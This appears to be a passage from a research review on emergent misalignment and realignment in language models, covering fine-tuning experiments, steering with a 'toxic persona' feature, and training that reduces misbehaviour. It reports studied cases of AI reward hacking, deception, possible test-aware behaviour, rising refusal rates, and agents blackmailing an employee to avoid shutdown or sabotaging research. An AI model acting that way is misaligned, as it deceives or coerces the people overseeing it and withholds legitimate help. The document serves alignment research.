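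Wang and colleagues ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen and kept the top 1,000. To find out which of these affected the answers, they tested each one by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the representation of every token:

steered representation = representation + strength × direction

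A positive strength adds the feature and a negative one removes it. The strength was limited so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent.

The feature with the largest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Of the nine other features with the strongest effects, six involved sarcasm, mockery or understatement, such as satirical articles full of bad advice.

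These features suggest an explanation. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speakers, and a model learns to imitate them. A persona is a character with consistent traits that the model can represent and act out. In a simplified version with only two personas, the chance of an insecure answer is

P(insecure) = P(helpful) × P(insecure | helpful) + P(toxic) × P(insecure | toxic)

Suppose the helpful persona writes insecure code 1% of the time and the toxic one 80% of the time. If the model plays the toxic persona 1% of the time, it writes insecure code about 2% of the time. If it plays the toxic persona 90% of the time, that rises to about 72%. Training on insecure code could therefore work by making the model play the toxic persona more often, which would also change its answers about politics or medicine. Training on good answers should have the opposite effect.

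A reinforcement learning experiment provided some independent support. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, and it too became misaligned. A reward is a single number, with much less information than a written answer, so the model was probably drawing on something it already represented. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona."

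The two-persona explanation is too simple. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of bad behavior, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of any single feature.

### Realigning GPT-4o

To test whether narrow fine-tuning could reverse the misalignment, Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it separately on secure code and on correct health advice. Each run lasted 35 steps, with four examples per step. The researchers give the total as 120 examples, but 35 steps of four make 140.

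After 35 steps, the model trained on secure code gave misaligned answers to the 44 questions 0.1% of the time, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. The rate for the model trained on health advice was 0.5%. In both cases, reversing the misalignment took about 2% as many examples as causing it. The researchers called this "emergent re-alignment," though others usually call it realignment.

The health result is more surprising. Correct answers about health don't mention code, world domination or Nazis, but after training on them, the model almost stopped giving misaligned answers about other subjects.

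At the end of the two runs, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the original subject undo more of the fine-tuning, while examples from another subject mainly stop the bad behavior from spreading. A model could therefore seem realigned in conversation but still write insecure code.

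On a wider set of tests, every kind of misaligned behavior became less common, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues also trained another copy of GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. It became more deceptive but still scored 0% on the main test's 44 questions, so that test can miss real problems. They warned that their result applies to this type of misalignment and does not show that light fine-tuning can fix every kind.

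### Matching the task and subject

Two training sets are too few to show how far good examples can differ from the bad ones and still reverse the misalignment, so *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) used 12. Each set combines one of three subjects (medicine, finance or sports) with one of four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing or summarizing), and has 4,100 prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. In one bad answer from the medical advice set, the assistant tells someone who feels better to stop taking an antidepressant without seeing a doctor.

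Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B were each misaligned by fine-tuning separately on each set of bad answers. Every misaligned model was then realigned separately on each set of good answers, for 144 combinations per starting model. The final test had 240 prompts on 29 subjects.

Misalignment carried over well to other subjects when the task stayed the same, but less well to other tasks. For instance, a model trained on bad medical tutoring was more likely to give bad financial tutoring than bad medical critiques. Realignment depended much less on matching the original subject or task. Most sets of good answers brought misalignment close to zero, whatever bad answers the model had first been trained on.

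This is good evidence that realignment is broad but not that it is quick, because each run used as many good examples as bad ones. Using so many examples may also hide differences between the sets, because once most rates are near zero, a set that works quickly looks the same as one that works slowly. Repeating the experiment with 50 or 100 examples would better test whether matching the task helps.

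Askin and colleagues also realigned models by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. An aligned teacher restored the student's alignment even when both models were processing the same bad answers that had misaligned the student, so realignment probably doesn't require training on good advice. But the teacher's probabilities contain far more information than a few correct answers, and they train the student directly to imitate an aligned model.

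Misaligned teachers had a weaker effect. Their students became misaligned, but less so than the teachers. Askin and colleagues suggest this may be because all these models had extensive safety training before the experiment, so good training returns them to a state they have already learned.

### Incomplete reversals

Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that ordinary questions would not reveal. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. After all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When the researchers told it to write its answers as Python strings, which made the test look more like the insecure-code data, the misalignment rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher than without the instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in this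 format.

A rate of 0.41% is low, and most of the misalignment was gone, but even 10,000 good examples did not restore the original model exactly. Wang and colleagues' 44 questions would not have detected remaining misalignment that depended on the format.

Mixing good and bad examples in one dataset hid much more misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when asked for Python strings. Wang and colleagues had seen a possible internal sign of hidden misalignment. In their mixtures, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

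In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found more misalignment left in small models after realignment. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 insecure programs, then on the same number of correct answers to the same questions. They measured how harmful the models' responses were, which options the models chose when asked about their intentions, and how the models rated themselves on traits such as good or evil. The table gives averages for the three sizes, where 0 is the best score and 1 the worst.

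| Measure | Trivia, misaligned | Trivia, realigned | Code, misaligned | Code, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmful stated intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The largest model recovered best. Its harmfulness after trivia training fell from 0.80 to 0.18, while the original models averaged 0.07. The smallest model's harmfulness after code training did not fall. This test was more demanding than Wang and colleagues', because the prompts tried to provoke abuse or harmful advice and only the worst of ten responses counted.

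Vaugrante and colleagues emphasize that the three measures rise and fall together, as expected if a single disposition affected all of them. But the table shows that after realignment on trivia, the models' stated intentions were almost harmless, while their responses were still more than halfway from harmless to their worst level. Asking a realigned model about its intentions would therefore make it look safer than it is.

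Recovery can be even weaker when the original training was openly harmful instead of narrow. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), researchers made Llama 3.1 unsafe and then tried to realign it with a well-known preference dataset. Its unsafety score fell only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, and later rounds of harmful and corrective training left the score at about 0.77. Training on the harmful dataset with its preferences reversed worked better, but it did not simply reverse the changes the harmful training had made.

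### The response-length objection

Realignment may appear fast and strong partly because of the length of the good answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the opposite order, starting and ending with safe advice. GPT-4o wrote the 6,000 safe answers to the same questions that the risky ones answered. At regular points in training, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each of eight ordinary questions.

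In the first experiment, misalignment dropped sharply within 40 safe examples, and the model stayed aligned even when the researchers trained it on risky advice again. But they then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so they adjusted the safe answers to a similar length and repeated the experiment.

Rao and colleagues write in their abstract that rapid realignment "largely" disappeared under this control, but the results in the paper itself are less drastic. The caption for the length-matched runs still describes a trend of realignment, and the discussion describes models that could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Only the lasting resistance to further bad training clearly disappeared. The researchers do not state how many length-matched examples realignment took, so the control may have slowed realignment without preventing it.

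They do not explain why length matters. One possibility is that 40 long answers amount to more training than 40 short ones because they contain more tokens. A model that learns to write longer answers may also include more warnings and qualifications, which could improve its score without much change in its other behavior.

The objection weakens any claim based on the number of examples alone, including the 140 in Wang and colleagues' experiment. It matters less for the finding that good examples from one subject can improve behavior in another, since realignment still occurred when answers were matched for length. Rao and colleagues also studied only one model in detail, which has 14 billion parameters, so the effect may be smaller or larger in GPT-4o. Repeating Wang and colleagues' two runs with answers matched for length would resolve much of this uncertainty.

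### A shared disposition or shallow damage

Realignment is evidence that the misaligned behaviors depend on a shared disposition, such as how strongly the model represents a toxic persona. If fine-tuning had separately taught GPT-4o to praise Nazis, recommend crimes and seek power, there would be no obvious reason for training on correct health advice to remove all three. The steering experiments are more direct evidence, because adding or subtracting one feature changed many kinds of answers.

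The reversal may also have been easy because the misalignment was shallow. GPT-4o had received extensive training as a helpful assistant before it was fine-tuned on insecure code. The fine-tuning may have suppressed this default behavior without erasing it, in which case almost any ordinary assistant data might bring it back. The single refusal that restored safe behavior in a damaged Llama 2 model could have worked the same way.

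Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments support this reading. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of about 40, before its behavior elsewhere got measurably worse. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. Experiments with a single Qwen model had led Betley and colleagues to doubt that stopping early would help.

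In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more, as one would expect if fine-tuning undoes earlier training. But damage to safety training can't fully explain emergent misalignment, because Betley and colleagues produced it in a Qwen model that had only been pretrained, and Wang and colleagues produced it in their helpful-only model. Realigning models like these would show whether good behavior returns without earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues' realignment runs don't answer this, because they used the standard GPT-4o, which had already been safety-trained.

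The two explanations are compatible, since a small change to a shared disposition could affect many behaviors at once and also be easy to reverse. But the explanations have different implications for safety training. If good examples strengthen a general disposition, narrow safety training might improve a model beyond its starting point. If they only remove recent damage, realignment shows how durable the earlier training was but little about what narrow training could add.

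Realignment also provides little evidence about refusals. Betley and colleagues' misaligned models still refused most harmful requests, and Rao and colleagues saw no strong change on a jailbreak benchmark. The good examples mainly restored harmless answers to harmless questions. Training good behavior into a model that wasn't deliberately misaligned first is a harder test, because there is no recent damage to undo.

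## Training good behavior in one domain and testing others

Emergent alignment is a broad improvement in behavior after training on a narrow set of good examples. Two studies from June 2026 looked for it in models that nobody had deliberately misaligned. One taught a model that had no prior safety training to refuse a single kind of harmful request, and the other rewarded an OpenAI model for good behavior in health conversations.

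An earlier experiment for a Harvard course, described in the blog post *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, shows how hard it is to interpret a small effect. The experimenters fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 6,000 answers to bioethics questions. GPT-4o had written the answers based on four standard principles of medical ethics. The model's average alignment score on 50 questions about environmental policy rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100, mainly because its answers stayed closer to the question. Training on 600 examples had not worked.

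The same model improved more when trained on its own answers to everyday prompts, which had no particular ethical content. Its score on a different set of questions rose from 76.6 to about 88. A five-point gain on this kind of score is therefore weak evidence that a model learned anything about ethics.

### Refusing one kind of harm

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, found a much larger effect. They started with a helpful-only version of Mistral 7B, which gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. This model had hardly any refusal behavior to restore, unlike the safety-trained Llama 2 model that recovered after training on a single example.

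The training responses came from constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. The helpful-only model first answered a harmful request. A larger model then criticized the answer using the constitution and rewrote it. After three rounds, the final version became a training example.

There were four constitutions, each with ten articles:

- The consequentialist one judges actions by their outcomes.
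- The deontological one sets duties and prohibitions that hold whatever the outcome.
- The virtue ethics one asks the model to exercise good character and judgment.
- The "Subordinate" one, based on Aristotle's account of natural slavery, leaves all goals to humans.

Del Pinal and colleagues trained three models for each constitution. Each model learned from 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half responses to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered many categories for the broad model, only harassment for one narrow model, and only illegal acts for the other.

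For each narrow version, the researchers filtered one category out of the data. Two AI models checked 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and the researchers removed the two prompts that the models flagged. A similar check of 700 illegal-act prompts found no misinformation. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer. Before safety training, this share was 97.6% for chemical and biological requests and 90.7% for misinformation requests.

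| Constitution | All categories, broad training | All categories, harassment only | All categories, illegal acts only | Chemical and biological, harassment only | Misinformation, illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% | 44.3% | 13.3% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% | 36.7% | 15.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 31.9% | 24.4% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% | 44.3% | 28.9% |

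The last two columns are the best evidence of transfer. Training on harassment eliminated 55% to 67% of harmful answers about chemical and biological topics, and training on illegal acts eliminated 68% to 85% of harmful answers about misinformation. Broad training usually worked better. It cut harmful answers to chemical and biological requests to between 8% and 14%.

The results for all categories are harder to interpret because the researchers filtered each training set for only one other category. Requests for help with illegal acts could easily overlap with cybercrime or drugs. This overlap may be why the models trained on illegal acts gave harmful chemical or biological answers only 5% to 14% of the time, about as rarely as the broadly trained models.

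Del Pinal and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. The ordinary examples in the training data probably kept the models from refusing everything, but the models could still have learned to refuse any request that sounded alarming.

### Differences between the constitutions

The best constitution depended on the training data. The virtue ethics model was safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was safest after training on harassment. On misinformation, the consequentialist model did about as well as the virtue ethics and deontological models after broad training, but clearly worse than both after training on illegal acts. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore argue that developers should test both how safe a constitution makes a model on familiar requests and how far its effects carry over.

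That advice is sensible, but the rankings are too uncertain to favor a particular ethical theory. Each combination of constitution and training set had only one model, so some of the differences could come from chance in training. The significance tests also counted five answers to the same prompt as five independent observations, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The most consistent result is that the Subordinate constitution had the highest overall rate of harmful answers under all three kinds of training.

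The researchers also asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics. Before safety training, the model gave the deontological answer on 63% of the relevant statements. After training only on harassment, the rate rose to 96% with the deontological constitution and fell to 32% with the consequentialist one. The consequentialist model's agreement with utilitarianism rose from 61% to 84%.

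The other two constitutions had less clear effects. The virtue ethics model had little room to improve, because the original model already agreed with virtue ethics 93% of the time. Narrow training with the Subordinate constitution raised deference to authority from 57% to 63–68%, while broad training lowered it to 33%, mostly because the broadly trained model avoided taking a position.

Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that each constitution brings out its own ethical persona, not just a generic good assistant. This fits the persona selection model, the idea that pretraining teaches a model many characters and later training selects and refines one. But the training examples suggest a simpler explanation, because their refusals include explicit statements of the ethical theory. In one deontological example, the assistant declines to help ruin a coworker's reputation and adds that the rightness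 of an action doesn't depend on its outcome. A model trained on hundreds of such responses would probably agree with that statement when asked.

The models learned more than how to refuse, since they repeated the reasons for their refusals in a different kind of test. The experiment doesn't show whether they would act on those reasons in an unfamiliar dilemma.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

Refusing harmful requests is only a small part of good behavior. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained an OpenAI model on fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious risks, and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). Some traits had less to do with ethics, such as fitting a lot of useful content into a short answer.

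A language model wrote the training data. Given descriptions of one trait and one of twelve domains, which ranged from health and law to music and national security, it wrote a conversation in which the right response was not obvious, along with criteria for a good answer. For example, to test caution in engineering, a user might need help with a risky firmware update, and a good answer would suggest rolling it out in stages.

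Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed these conversations into OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning data so that they made up 5% of the total. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the usual data. The comparison therefore shows the effect of replacing 5% of the usual data with these conversations.

On new conversations testing seven of the trained traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The more important tests were 53 evaluations that the researchers had not built from the trait data. These covered deception, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task), safety, health and other subjects.

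The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of the 53 evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, it was significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real users. The model improved on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real conversations may have left less room for improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues also could not rule out that the model had learned to recognize tests and behave better in them.

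The outside evaluations also overlapped somewhat with the training data. One of the twelve domains was AI research, including oversight and safety, and training a model to be truthful should help on a test of deception. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but see it as part of their hypothesis that many kinds of good behavior depend on a few underlying tendencies. A stricter test of transfer would train the model on a domain far from the evaluations.

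### The health-only run

In the stricter test, the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations, with rewards for beneficial behavior. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the health-trained model with the baseline on 19 non-health evaluations. The health-trained model did better on 17, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. Fourteen of the improvements were significant, and one evaluation showed a significant decline. The table gives four of the results; higher scores are better.

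| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only model | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | Yes |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | Yes |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 | Yes |
| Misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | No (p = 0.27) |

Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote in a summary for OpenAI's alignment blog that the health-only result had initially surprised them. They compared it to OpenAI's earlier finding that training on bad health advice makes a model broadly misaligned. The parallel is imperfect because the "misalignment" evaluation was the only one in the table that did not improve significantly.

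The largest gain in the table is on coding tasks that a model cannot complete honestly. Health conversations may have helped because a good answer about a symptom often has to admit what the model doesn't know, which is similar to admitting that a programming task is impossible. The training covered one subject but probably a range of behaviors. It could have rewarded honesty, caution and concern for the user, whereas the insecure-code experiments trained a model to do one specific thing.

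Another measurement makes the coding result less certain. In the main comparison, the model trained in all twelve domains also improved on the impossible coding tasks. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether a monitor could detect bad behavior on such tasks, this model misbehaved about as often as the baseline, with both between 47% and 50% of the time. They did not report this test for the health-only model.

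"Health-only" also refers only to the added 5% of the data. The rest was OpenAI's standard mixture, and the company uses health data at several stages of training. The run is good evidence that rewarding better behavior in health conversations can affect behavior on other subjects, but it doesn't show that health data alone could produce a well-behaved model.

A score of 0.400 on the coding tasks also leaves a lot of room for improvement. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast (Qureshi, 2026) that he expects narrow ethical training to spread to other behavior when the starting model is misaligned, much as narrow bad training does. But he thinks developers will probably still need elaborate training even if good behavior generalizes, because there are many ways to be misaligned and they want one specific kind of alignment with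 very few failures.

### Testing other explanations

The model trained in all twelve domains improved on nine of ten health and mental-health evaluations. Those gains could have come simply from practice with health questions, so Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model after removing all health and science conversations from the added 5%. The second model made similar gains on health evaluations, including HealthBench, which grades answers with criteria written by physicians. The standard data stayed the same, as in the health-only run, so this model may still have trained on some health questions.

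The improvements could also have come from the conversations rather than the rewards. To test this, the researchers trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for generic helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven.

This is one of the study's most informative controls because it shows that exposure to difficult ethical situations wasn't enough. It doesn't fully establish that the moral content of the reward was responsible, because the beneficial rewards relied on criteria specific to each conversation, and more precise feedback might have helped by itself. Jagadeesh and colleagues also used this control only for the twelve-domain data, not for the health-only run.

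More frequent refusals explain some of the gains. On the alignment evaluations, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% in the baseline to 23.9% in the twelve-domain model. On ordinary conversations, it rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The biggest increase, from 7% to 40%, was on an evaluation of users' emotional reliance on the model.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then compared the two models only on prompts that neither had refused. The trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110. They conclude that refusals do not explain the improvement.

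But seven of these 20 evaluations measured the traits the model had been trained on. The average gain was about 0.20 on those seven and 0.06 on the other 13. The gain was 0.023 or less on six of the 13, including the evaluations of scheming, general misalignment and compliance with OpenAI's behavior guidelines. Refusals could account for much of the improvement in the full results on these evaluations.

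The comparison might also understate the benefit of training, because it excludes prompts the trained model refused, and the model may have refused mainly where the baseline would have given a bad answer. Refusals can't explain the improvement on impossible coding tasks, because the trained model refused those less often than the baseline did and still scored 0.218 higher on the remaining prompts.

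The training did not reduce the model's abilities. Its score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on a graduate-level science test and from 23.4% to 30.5% on a software engineering test. These gains are surprisingly large for a change to 5% of the data, so the baseline may have been a less successful training run. The study's error bars reflect variation between test prompts, not between repeated training runs. However, the twelve-domain, health-only and no-health models all improved, while the generic-helpfulness model did not, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

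### Resistance to harmful prompts and fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the improvements would last under pressure. They added a prompt that told the model to play a particular role, then measured its average score on five health and mental-health evaluations.

| Added prompt | Baseline | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
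| Give disallowed mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful prompts lowered the trained model's score much less than the matched baseline's. The helpful prompt raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trained model had not become generally harder to steer. The comparison is fairly convincing because the baseline was matched. But all five evaluations concerned health or mental health, and health was among the training domains, so the result provides little evidence that resistance to harmful prompts transfers to new subjects.

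The fine-tuning test covered more subjects but had a weaker comparison. The researchers fine-tuned two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had received the beneficial-trait training, and the other had received no reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
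| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behavior guidelines | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the bad behavior spread much less in the model trained on beneficial traits. The cause is unclear. Unlike the other model, that model had received both rewards for beneficial behavior and a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, and either could have made its behavior harder to change. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Fine-tuning the matched baseline on the same bad advice would separate the two effects.

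*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) uses the same term for a different method, which protects a model during harmful fine-tuning. As Qwen3 4B learned to write insecure code, a frozen copy of the model reviewed its answers to other questions. DPO then trained the model to prefer ethical alternatives to its unethical answers. The final alignment score was 91 out of 100, compared with 85 without protection, and the model still learned the coding task. Training on the good answers alone did not work. The method supplies good examples throughout the harmful training, so it doesn't test whether good behavior from one domain spreads to another.

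### Correlations between alignment scores

If good behavior in health and good behavior in coding depend on the same disposition, models that do well on one alignment evaluation should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for this pattern in the results of 13 released OpenAI models on 33 evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated how closely the two rankings of the models agreed, on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (opposite order).

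The average correlation was 0.107. When the researchers shuffled each evaluation's scores at random, the average fell between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of trials. The correlation was weak, but larger than chance would predict.

They also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This first component accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% for shuffled scores. For comparison, if every pair of n evaluations had the same correlation r, the first component would account for

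(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

With 33 evaluations and a correlation of 0.107, this share is about 13%, but the actual share is twice as large. With only 13 models, some of the difference is due to chance, as the shuffled scores show. The rest suggests that some groups of evaluations rise and fall together, while others are unrelated or move in opposite directions. For example, two evaluations of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) agreed closely, but two evaluations of reward hacking did not.

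General ability explains part of the pattern. After the researchers removed the variation associated with performance in science, math and coding, the average correlation fell to 0.063, but the first component's share stayed about the same, at 28.8%.

They then tested whether a component calculated from 32 evaluations could predict how the models ranked on the remaining one. The average correlation between prediction and result was 0.288, or 0.165 after removing the effect of general ability. Even the higher correlation explains only about 8% of the variation, so a model's score on the common component is a weak predictor of how it will do on a particular evaluation.

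The choice of models weakens the evidence further. All 13 came from OpenAI, and many were successive versions of similar systems. If the company worked on deception, factual accuracy and sycophancy at the same time, scores on all three could improve together without a shared disposition. Related models also aren't independent observations, so comparing the results with randomly shuffled scores probably overstates their certainty.

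The beneficial-trait score had a higher average correlation with the other evaluations, at 0.25. It correlated most strongly with a test of factual accuracy (0.85) and a test of deception (0.84), so any common factor it captures may reflect honesty more than good behavior in general.

The correlations weakly support a common factor, but they don't support a single scale on which a model is more or less aligned. The health-only run is stronger evidence that different kinds of good behavior are connected, because the researchers changed the training in one domain and measured the effects in others.

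## Training on advice and documents and testing agents

An agent can do harm that a chatbot can't, because it can send emails, run programs and change files without a person approving each step. Most safety data consists of conversations, so an agent's safety depends partly on how well that training carries over to agent tasks. In 2026 several teams tried to improve agents by training them on conversations about ethical problems, or on articles and stories about AI, instead of on agent tasks. The conversations worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the articles and stories had much less consistent effects.

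### Good actions and the reasons for them

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, a model that handles email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this behavior in its Claude models.

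The researchers mainly blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which was chat without tools. They think that in situations this training did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name, which fits this account.

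The main measure was how often the model took a harmful action, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, keeping only those in which the assistant behaved well. The rate fell to 15%, a surprisingly small drop for training data so similar to the tests.

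The researchers then generated new responses using an added instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without it. The assistant avoided the harmful action in both datasets but explained its ethical obligations at more length in the new one. Training on the best version of the new data reduced the rate to about 3%.

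| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios with good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with good actions and ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The added instruction could also have changed other features of the responses, such as their length, which complicated the realignment results. Some comparisons gave similar results when each dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, but this controls for the number of examples, not their length.

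### Advice to users

The most efficient dataset contained conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. In one published example, an engineer who protects a power grid from hackers asks how far automated defenses should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number and says the decision should involve the grid's operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators. It suggests immediate automation only for low-impact measures that are easy to reverse.

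Claude models wrote this data in several steps. One wrote a scenario based on part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude and then revised it. Claude was then instructed to follow the constitution and answered the user in the scenario, and a final step rewrote the answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped the revision of the scenarios, the rate of harmful actions was 2%, within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewrite, it was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The unrewritten answers came from a safety-trained model with good instructions, so they were probably not bad, and a fairly subtle difference in quality seems to have determined whether the training worked.

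The advice data differ from the tests in format more than in subject. They contain no agent tasks or threats to shut the AI down. But the researchers began by describing the behavior that worried them, an AI's willingness to take extreme action in its own interest, and asked for principles relevant to it. The users in the advice data could often reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, much as the AI could in the tests. The result is therefore strong evidence that the training transfers from chat to agent tasks, but weaker evidence that it transfers to unrelated kinds of wrongdoing.

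Anthropic's broader automated assessment gives some evidence of wider transfer. The model trained on advice scored better overall on misaligned behavior than the models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of test-like data. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The two released models differ in many other ways, so the experimental comparison is more informative.

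Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an independent test of this approach on Gemini 3 Flash. The team trained the model on single-turn conversations, mostly requests for difficult advice, and used a second model to criticize and rewrite the responses. They then ran four tests:

- an email agent facing a threat to its autonomy
- an agent under pressure to break rules to meet a target
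- a therapist with a delusional client
- five-turn conversations with an auditor trying to provoke bad behavior

The training improved the results on all four, though on some only mildly.

Google DeepMind's team also found that such tests can mislead. Their advice data contained no tool calls, and some versions of the model got worse at using tools. A model that can no longer use a tool can appear to be refusing to misuse it, just as a model that writes gibberish can appear less toxic. Mixing in ordinary training data reduced the problem. Another early version, trained on many examples of the model asking for clarification, began asking for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

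### Constitution documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried synthetic document training. They took pretrained models and trained them further on generated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then used a small amount of general chat data to turn the models into assistants. With a large set of documents that emphasized stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

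The researchers did not aim the stories at blackmail or the other tests, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. In one experiment, they added about 12,000 stories in which an AI sets healthy boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm under pressure, and harmful behavior fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They don't know whether other stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well without these psychological themes. Training on more text also helped, and blackmail was still declining at about 350 million tokens.

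Models learned the facts of the constitution better from documents than from chat versions of the same material. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns most of its knowledge from ordinary text, while an unfamiliar claim in a chat answer might teach it that the assistant makes things up. Models that knew the constitution better also blackmailed less, so they had learned more than how to recite it. But their answers depended on whether the researchers asked what Claude believes or what "you" believe, a sign that the models had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

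The researchers used reinforcement learning to train several versions of a smaller Claude model on tasks that reward harmlessness, and the versions that had started with constitution documents kept their advantage. Good behavior should persist easily through this kind of training, since the training rewards it. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

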